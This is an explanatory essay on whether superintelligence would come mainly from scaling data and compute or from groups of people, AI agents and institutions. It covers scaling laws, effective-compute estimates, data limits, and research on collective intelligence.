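# Whether superintelligence would come from data and computing power or from people and technology working in groups

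## What exactly is in dispute?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly all domains. It would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. Researchers disagree about what would produce superintelligence. On the scaling view, it would come mainly from applying more data and computing power to general learning methods. On the social view, it would come mainly from the way people, AI systems, tools and institutions work together. The two sides often describe the same machines, and part of their disagreement is about words.

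### How a model is made and run

A current AI model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which are adjusted during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in text, code and other material that people have made. After each error, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve similar predictions. Later stages use examples of instructions with good answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) report in *From AGI to ASI*, a long survey from Google DeepMind, that over the past year these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. The parameters are fixed once training ends, so a user's conversation does not change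 them.

In this debate, data means everything the model trains on, including a growing share that other models and simulators generate. Compute means arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is used to make the model, and some laws and company policies apply only once it passes a set number of operations, known as a compute threshold. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. Developers can also use it to increase ability, by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers or by running many copies side by side.

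Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, and researchers count that saving as extra hardware in a measure called effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten, and they warn that each factor is uncertain. Advocates of scaling combine this growth with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. But the gain in algorithmic efficiency comes largely from researchers' work, so even this measure of computing power includes a contribution from people.

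An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent group is several agents that exchange information or divide up work. An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a short manifesto for the social view, gives the example of a courtroom, which works with any competent judge, attorney and jury because the duties belong to the role. A sociotechnical system is people, institutions and technology considered as one working whole.

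### Where to set the bar

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on work that can be split into parallel parts, and adding intellects or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that are beyond other animals.

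According to *collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the performance of a collective superintelligence across many very general domains must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system". On a natural reading, today's companies and research fields are among those current systems, so they do not qualify merely by outperforming one person.

Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually build the others, so the differences between them matter most at the start. *Superintelligence 5* argues that, at the start, speed helps more than numbers. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Groups also have to spend time communicating, and some work can't be divided. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system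 could try different approaches one after another. The argument is about what is possible and leaves cost aside, so a developer who cannot run one copy of a system a thousand times faster may still be able to run a thousand copies.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with organisations. They describe AGI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as exceeding large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They suggest that ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Without the limit on technology, the experts could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem.

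They take inspiration from a formal measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the survey's own contributors, proposed in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent under test and μ runs over every environment, with its rewards, that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum. The formula has no term for what is inside π, which matters for this debate because one network, a million copies of it, or a firm with its staff and computers would each receive a single number.

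Definitions in words are less neutral. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition. He reasoned that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He did allow for an ensemble of networked computers. Under that definition, a group of AI agents could be a superintelligence if it worked as one intellect, but a research institute could not, whatever it discovered.

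Thomas Malone, who studies organisations, is at the other extreme. In an interview with strategy+business, he defined collective intelligence as groups of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent. That covers armies, companies, countries and families, and it needs no computers. If superintelligence were defined this loosely, the social view would already be correct, since such groups are thousands of years old. It is more useful to say that a group has collective intelligence only when it does better than its best member working alone. Even by this standard, the cases differ. The examples in AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* include ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one person in it. The hospital's wider range is much closer to the ability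 in dispute than the therapists' greater volume.

The DeepMind bar prevents existing organisations from qualifying this easily, but it has its own bias. It compares a system that is artificial by definition with people who have no modern AI. If a laboratory of scientists and AI agents outperformed every research field of 2010, it would be unclear whether to count it as superintelligence, a step towards it, or a better kind of human organisation.

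Genewein and colleagues also consider a rule that favours one side more strongly. Under it, a system counts as ASI once it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. If people still improved the result, the AI would not yet be superintelligent, so the claim that superintelligence needs people would be false by definition. Genewein and colleagues prefer the organisational bar, partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards outputs that people find worthwhile.

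### Three claims under two labels

The labels "scaling" and "social" cover three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The single-model claim: one model, trained and run with enough data and compute, would suffice.
- The agent-group claim: groups of AI agents would suffice, even if no member were superhuman.
- The mixed-system claim: superintelligence needs people, AI and institutions working together.

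The single-model and agent-group claims are about what is enough to produce superintelligence, so a person can accept both. The mixed-system claim is about what is necessary, and it conflicts with both. A milder version, that mixed systems will get there sooner or more safely, conflicts with neither.

Much of the case for the social view supports the milder version. Evans and colleagues call the vision of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions, and later trillions, of AI agents in arrangements where humans stay in the loop. This is a forecast of how AI will develop, and it could come true even if a laboratory with enough chips could have reached the same ability without those people.

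Both sides can claim groups of AI agents as support, because the agents work together and every agent runs on compute. Genewein and colleagues describe a case in which individual models stall near human level while effective compute keeps growing. Developers could then run millions of instances within a few years and let them split up problems as firms and markets do. If such groups became superhuman, a scaling advocate could claim the result because more compute had been enough to get there, even though no single instance was a genius. A social advocate could also claim it, because the extra ability would have come from the division of labour. Both could likewise claim patchwork AGI, which is general ability that first appears in a network of agents none of which has it alone.

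To tell the two readings apart, an experimenter would have to change either the compute or the organisation while holding the other fixed. Genewein and colleagues also treat how to organise a group and how much computing power to give it as separate questions.

### The ancestry of the argument

One tradition treats the machine as part of a human team's equipment. In a 1962 research report, the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote about augmenting human intellect, by which he meant equipping people to solve harder problems. *Types of collective intelligence* (A Medley of Potpourri, 2018) recounts that he predicted a multiplier effect when people worked on problems in groups, and that he illustrated it with three people working together in this augmented way.

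In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good considered the machine by itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This is the classic form of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, but if designing a computer takes a whole industry, a machine that outdoes any one engineer has not yet outdone the industry. The DeepMind survey addresses this gap by setting the bar at organisations instead of individuals.

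The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew on both traditions in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the human mind. He thought that joining people and machines was very likely an easier route than AI alone because, in humans, evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Evans and colleagues cite the essay as a source for the idea of a singularity with one titanic mind, but it also includes networks and their users. Vinge wrote that every route except the biological one depends in large part on better hardware, so on the network route, hardware would be a major cause of an intelligence that resides in a network of machines and people.

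Vinge also questioned whether more of the same kind of thinking would be enough. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. The same doubt applies to running more copies of a model, since a million copies may share whatever blind spot one copy has.

### Four pathways, three questions

Genewein and colleagues map the ground between AGI and superintelligence as four pathways:

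- Scaling compute, models and data. Nobody knows how far increases in scale will go on turning into increases in ability.
- Algorithmic paradigm shifts, meaning new architectures or ways of learning that depart sharply from present practice. These are nearly impossible to forecast.
- Group agents, in which superintelligence emerges from many AGI agents that someone orchestrates or that organise themselves. Researchers understand such emergence poorly.
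- Recursive improvement, in which AI contributes to AI research. The loop could accelerate sharply, fade quickly, or do anything in between.

Progress can happen on all four pathways at once, and a gain on one may speed up the others. For example, cheaper compute makes larger training runs and larger agent groups more affordable. Only scaling has a historical record that forecasters can extrapolate from. This gives it an advantage in debates about forecasts, but it is not evidence that the other pathways are weaker. Paradigm shifts do not fit neatly on either side of the debate, since a new idea is neither more compute nor a better organisation. None of the four pathways corresponds to the mixed-system claim, because the survey treats cooperation between people and AI groups as a research and design problem rather than a separate pathway.

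A hypothetical case shows what the two sides need to distinguish. At a drug company, three hundred scientists direct a million copies of one model, and together they find treatments that no research field could have found before.

The ability might come from the compute that went into the model, the human knowledge in its training data, the way the copies divide the work, or the scientists' choice of problems. The company could find out by changing one of these and keeping the others the same.

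The dispute is partly about where the ability is located. If one copy on a single machine can do the same work more slowly, the ability is in the model. If the ability vanishes when the copies can no longer communicate, it belongs to the agent group. If it vanishes when the scientists leave, it belongs to the company. Locating the ability doesn't establish its cause, because a group's ability may still come mostly from the computing power behind each member.

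A shortage of chips, electricity or data could limit a superintelligence's growth, as could the effort of coordinating a million copies. So could the time that physical processes take, such as cell growth and chemical reactions. If the slowest step is a clinical trial, ten times more compute will bring few extra treatments to patients, even if compute produced the superintelligence's abilities.

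## Why might data and computing power be enough?

The case for scale began with the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of it and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use far more of it eventually overtakes the hand-built one.

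Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to program what people understand about the game, but the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving however much computing power is added.

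The examples don't quite show that more compute wins. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, unless something guides the search. The gains came from better search methods, which people had to invent. Sutton's history is therefore evidence that the inventions that last are those that keep improving results as compute grows. Today's models also only partly meet the standard his essay sets. He wanted agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered, but language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

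### What scaling laws predict

Sutton did not quantify how much extra compute improves performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did so for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss, which is the average penalty for its predictions of the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that gives the correct token a high probability has a low loss. As long as data and compute were plentiful, each doubling of model size cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

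They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and came to a different conclusion: the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. They fitted their results with this formula:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never entirely predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

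To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs about 100 times the compute. Its loss would be

$$L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$$

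A hundredfold increase in compute therefore halves the avoidable part of the loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would roughly halve it again.

Chinchilla is evidence against crediting compute alone. An earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, so the two used about the same compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Apart from some small technical changes, the improvement came from knowing how to divide the compute between model size and data.

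The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the formula with those constants fitted them badly. The program fitting the constants had stopped too early, and rounding made the errors worse. The corrected constants give a predicted loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model with ten times the parameters and data.

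The new fit still supports training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found this advice robust. But the estimated floor, E, rose from 1.69 to 1.82, which reduces Chinchilla's avoidable loss (the amount above the floor) from about 0.25 to 0.16. The curve is therefore more reliable for predicting the next model's loss than for predicting where improvement ends. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it also remains unclear why loss follows a power law, so a long extrapolation relies on a pattern without an agreed explanation.

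### From loss to ability

A model's loss does not directly measure what it can do. In the worked example, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%, which does not show whether the larger model can prove theorems. Small gains can still matter a great deal on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time, but raising its accuracy to 99% per step will raise its completion rate to about 90%. Steady improvement can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability, and Genewein and colleagues note that at least some apparent jumps may come from the way tests are scored.

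There is some direct evidence that loss predicts ability. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models after similar amounts of reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more problems on the first attempt, and this relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning compute. Before reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted performance less well. Pretraining seems to give models potential that only later training brings out.

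Reinforcement learning also has scaling laws, but they have a different shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the early part of a training run was enough to predict the rest, and that different methods approached different performance ceilings. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot of it. This fits Sutton's lesson, but it also means a developer with a poor method can't get past its ceiling by using more compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, in mathematics, larger models learned more from the same compute and data, but this advantage shrank as the models grew.

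Developers had plenty of room to expand reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Developers can't repeat that expansion now that the later stages of training have caught up with pretraining in compute. Once reinforcement learning uses half of all training compute, it can't grow much faster than the total.

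Developers can also use more compute when the model answers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model of Chinchilla's size that reasons for 10,000 tokens would therefore use about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, less than a 400-millionth of its training compute. For one hard problem, a developer can multiply this many times over. For hundreds of millions of questions a day, the same reasoning would use as much compute as a new training run every day or so. Longer reasoning can thus raise a system's best performance well before developers can offer that performance to everyone.

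### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute combines these gains into a single measure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about 11-fold a year through cheaper computing, higher spending and better algorithms. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example would take about two years. At their rounded figure of tenfold a year, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. Much of the recent confidence in scale is based on forecasts of this kind, such as those Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024.

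The three factors are not equally well established. Computing per dollar has improved for six decades, but the record for algorithms is much shorter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures algorithmic progress by combining capability scores with data on training compute. Genewein and colleagues use a figure of threefold a year for algorithms, based on work on image recognition, and cite a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year across many tests. Most algorithmic gains come from many small improvements rather than breakthroughs.

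Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that, even if individual models stalled near human level, millions of much faster copies of them would amount to superintelligence. They suggest that the main question is whether scaling can continue for long enough. The argument assumes that the copies could work together well, so it depends on how much adding more agents helps.

### How much of the progress comes from compute?

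*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) weighs compute against ideas by comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and calculates training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. A regression then divides the differences in score among four sources: compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own techniques (the "secret sauce") and features of the individual model. On average, ten times more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

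At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The top model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The top model at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. In log-odds, the scale on which the regression adds up its effects, the change breaks down as follows:

| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
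| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one. The negative figure means GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, compared with other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 70B did compared with other Meta models.

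Compute matters less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of their compute than those at the 10th. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Ideas were the main reason existing abilities came to need less compute, while more compute was the main reason the best available ability improved.

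This is strong evidence about why the best models improved, but weaker evidence about where intelligence comes from. A regression can explain only the differences between models. All of these models learned from human writing, so the regression can't measure how much that writing contributed to what they have in common. Compute is also partly a measure of data here, because training on more tokens takes more compute. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of size and data for the large proprietary models, but scaling remained the main cause of frontier progress when they left those models out.

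They also excluded reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use to answer. When they added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though training compute was still the largest factor. This matters because most recent gains have come from reasoning models.

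Epoch AI tracks the progress of AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it created because the best models were reaching the top of individual tests. Each model's score combines at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace of improvement rose from roughly 8 points a year to 15 in about April 2024. The length of the tasks that models can complete also began growing faster that year.

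Reasoning models use far more compute, both in reinforcement learning and when they answer, which an advocate of scale can cite as support. But developers also needed a new way to turn compute into ability, because enlarging the older models, which improved less than half as fast, could not have produced the same improvement. The index also rose steadily while effective compute was multiplying every year. If each further gain of 14 points requires another such multiplication, progress will slow whenever the growth of compute slows.

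### Running out of text

Data may be the first obstacle to that growth. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 26.5 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion. Even these figures may understate the demand because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users has reason to train a smaller model on more data, because it will be cheaper to run.

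Genewein and colleagues cite projections that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, a limit known as the data wall. Under the formula, if Chinchilla's developers had been limited to 1.4 trillion tokens and had spent 100 times the compute on a larger model alone, the loss would have fallen to 1.87, instead of the 1.81 expected if the data had grown too. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on those tokens would only reach 1.85, so more compute could not make up for the missing data.

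Developers might get around a shortage of data by using computing power to make more. When they simply train models on the output of earlier models, performance levels off and can even degenerate. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) instead trains a generator to write new text from human-written sources and rewards it for text that is useful to the model being trained. Its results suggest that developers can get more out of the same sources if the new text stays faithful to them, though they still need the human-written text.

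A more radical answer is for models to learn from their own attempts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way. Its network suggested moves, a search improved on them, and the network then trained on the improved moves. Genewein and colleagues think language models could similarly reason at length to produce better answers than they would give immediately, then train on those answers. Simulations and reinforcement learning can also use compute to generate experience for models to learn from. If data generation could keep pace with compute, the data wall would slow progress without stopping it, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether data generation can keep pace.

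All of this requires some way to tell good output from bad. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a computer can run a program or check a formal proof. It's much harder to score a business strategy or a theory of history, and harder still once the answers are better than any expert could produce. Data may therefore stop being a limit in mathematics and programming but remain one in other fields. The result could be a system that is superhuman in some fields and ordinary in others, which would not yet be superintelligence.

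### Paying for more compute

Money is a simpler limit. If spending on hardware keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be almost 100 times today's level in five years. Whether anyone will pay that much depends on how much revenue AI generates, which Genewein and colleagues consider hard to predict. Adding chips also creates engineering problems, because processors in larger systems can spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

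Progress could continue even if spending levelled off. Better hardware and algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, so a hundredfold increase would take about three years instead of two. This estimate may be optimistic, since researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress could slow significantly if compute can't keep growing at its historical rate.

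Genewein and colleagues assume that the cost of using existing abilities falls fourfold each year, so a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. On that assumption, rising costs mainly make it harder to reach new levels of ability. Once a developer has paid to reach a new level, it may soon be cheap enough for very wide use.

### Whether the missing piece is an idea

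Some researchers think that neither larger models nor larger groups of them will be enough without new ideas. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes several of them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects a return to an age of research, "just with big computers".

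Much of the argument is about how much experience a system needs. A learner driver in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair because a teenager already has years of practice at seeing and moving, but the gap is so large that critics suspect current systems learn in the wrong way. Language models are also limited because they don't keep learning from their work.

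LeCun proposes a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A language model predicts the next token, whereas LeCun's system would compress what it observes into an abstract description, ignoring details that don't matter, and predict how that description will change. It would form a world model, an internal model of how actions lead to consequences, which an agent could use to try out plans before acting. A robot running a version of this system has moved objects it had never seen before. For now, such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks, according to Transformer.

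Learning from little experience would be very valuable where experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, but it isn't obviously necessary for superhuman ability in general. AlphaZero played vastly more games than any person could, and it still surpassed every human player because it could quickly play games against itself.

Even researchers who take scaling seriously accept part of the criticism. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe is not enough for human-level AI, and they list continual learning, longer memory and more reliable decision-making among the missing ingredients. They disagree with LeCun mainly about whether developers can add these to today's models or will have to replace the models. Their argument for adding them draws on the theory of ideal agents, in which an ideal agent combines a perfect predictor with a perfect planner.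 Pretraining on a vast range of text moves a model closer to perfect prediction, and reasoning and tools might supply the planning. They call the argument incomplete because it can't rule out a basic flaw that will show up later.

Results from 2026 make it harder to argue that current systems can only repeat what they have read. Genewein and colleagues list a proof from OpenAI about the equations of fluid flow, a machine-checkable proof of a conjecture in quantum computing, and nearly a thousand security flaws that an AI system found and validated in the Linux operating system. Most of their examples come from mathematics and software, where computers can do much of the checking. The examples provide little evidence about whether a model could learn a practical skill from 50 hours of experience. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

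Reasoning models suggest that both camps may be partly right. They needed a new training method, and developers then improved the results by using much more compute. Another such idea would give developers a reason to build more data centres, though LeCun thinks the next one will also give them a reason to abandon language models.

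## Why might intelligence depend on groups?

Supporters of the social view think human ability has mostly grown through changes in how people live and work together. They therefore think advocates of scale and critics such as LeCun are both wrong to start by trying to build a better individual machine. The fullest recent version of this case is a 2026 manifesto in *Science* by Evans and colleagues. They argue that because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains, the next one will too.

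### The argument from earlier leaps

Evans and colleagues build the argument in five steps, some of which have much better support than others:

1. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group, and not with the difficulty of the habitat. This rests on evidence, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's work on the "social brain hypothesis", but the evidence is a correlation.
2. Language allowed knowledge to build up over generations, so nobody had to work everything out again. The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls this the cultural ratchet. Few people doubt that it happens.
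3. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this knowledge into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The history is evidence, but the conclusion that the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe is an interpretation.
4. Language models learn from what people have written to one another, which makes AI the next stage of the same process. The source of the training data is a fact. How much of a model's ability it explains is in dispute.
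5. The next leap will therefore come from a new social unit, made up of people and AI agents. This step is an analogy.

The analogy draws on a theory in biology about "major transitions", such as the one from single cells to animals, in which separate units became parts of a larger whole. The manifesto opens with the claim that if AI follows the path of those transitions, the next leap will be plural and social. Evans and colleagues give reasons to find this plausible, but the history of past transitions doesn't guarantee it.

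The later leaps had to be social because brains evolve over hundreds of thousands of years, too slowly to transform human abilities within a few thousand. Early societies could not give anyone a larger brain, but an AI developer can do something close to that by training a larger model. History would look the same whether groups are the best route to greater intelligence or were the only route open at the time, so it is weak evidence about what will happen now that developers can use both groups and larger models.

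The manifesto also cites current experiments on the debate-like reasoning inside single models, and current agents that copy themselves, hand out subtasks and combine the results. Evans and colleagues propose a design in which an agent facing a hard problem would set up a group to discuss it. A member that got stuck could set up a subgroup, and each group would dissolve once it had done its job. This proposal is not a finding, but developers can test it. Evans and colleagues add that social scientists have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy and conflict affect performance, and that almost nobody has applied this work to AI reasoning.

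Even if the forecast is wrong, their point that human intelligence is already a collective property holds, and it makes the meaning of "human scale" unclear. A person with a library, a calculator and colleagues can do far more than the same person alone on an island. Any claim that a machine has matched or passed "a human" depends on which of the two it is compared with.

### Two claims that superintelligence is already here

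Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued in a November 2025 talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. His examples are corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which can do things that people can't do on their own.

Weyl thinks much of this ability comes from common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person can see that the emperor is naked, but the crowd can't act on it until a child laughs in public. Sharing information inside an organisation can have a similar effect. Under Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War, workers received selected information about the wider production process and became better at improving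 their own step.

Weyl therefore thinks the ability lies in the relations between people and shrinks when those relations break down, however many computers a society has. At a second lecture, in December 2025, he cited research showing that people badly misjudge how willing their political opponents are to tolerate violence. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, which hosted the lecture, he concluded that a society of well-informed individuals can still lose the ability to act together.

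In a 2026 perspective, RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes a "distributed superintelligence" made up of the millions of models, agents and applications already in use, which together have capabilities that no single model has. Unlike Weyl's superintelligence, which needs no computers, this one consists largely of them. RAND also gives a different cause. It says machines amplify ordinary intelligence because they are fast, have enormous memories and cost little to copy, which is close to an argument for computing power. RAND accepts that a single model might become superintelligent as well.

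Both claims depend on a low bar for superintelligence. A translation program and a chess program together have capabilities that neither has alone, and nobody would call the pair superintelligent. Weyl told his Harvard audience that it matters less whether a system does a task in a human-like way than whether it monitors itself and responds to information by its own internal logic. A system could do that without outperforming anyone. Neither claim meets the organisational bar that Genewein and colleagues set. The claims are better read as advice about where to look for power and danger than as reports that what Bostrom or Good described has arrived.

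### Measuring the intelligence of a group

In 2010, Anita Woolley and four colleagues tested whether groups have an intelligence of their own, in two studies with 192 groups of up to five people. The groups worked on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas and negotiation. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor of intelligence. Woolley's team found the same pattern in groups. One factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. The figure for individuals is typically 30–50%, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a follow-up from 2014.

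A share of 43% sounds larger than it is. If a test has *k* tasks, and the scores on any two of them have the same correlation *r*, the main factor accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.27, the share is 42%, and it would be 20% even with no correlation. So a modest tendency for groups that do well on one task to do well on others is enough to produce the reported share.

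The factor also predicted how groups did on a further task. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) gives correlations of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design problem, which amount to 27% and 8% of the variation. The factor was only weakly correlated with the members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) gives correlations of 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. Groups did better when members took more equal turns speaking and were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, though the eye test is a weak measure because many people score close to the maximum.

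None of this shows that a group can outperform its best member, because the factor measures whether a group that does well on one task also does well on others. If every group in the study had scored below its cleverest member on every task, the factor could have been the same. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* distinguishes this statistical meaning of collective intelligence from the older one, in which interaction makes groups better than individuals. The older meaning is the one relevant to the debate about superintelligence, and the 2010 studies provide little evidence of collective intelligence in that sense.

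Critics doubted even the narrower finding. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson questioned whether a single general factor explains group performance. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, whose work Rowe and colleagues discuss, found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in performance between groups.

Woolley and her collaborators answered with a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. A single factor explained 44% of the variation in the groups' performance. The way members worked together predicted that factor better than individual skill or the make-up of the group did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes collaboration as about twice as important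 as skill.

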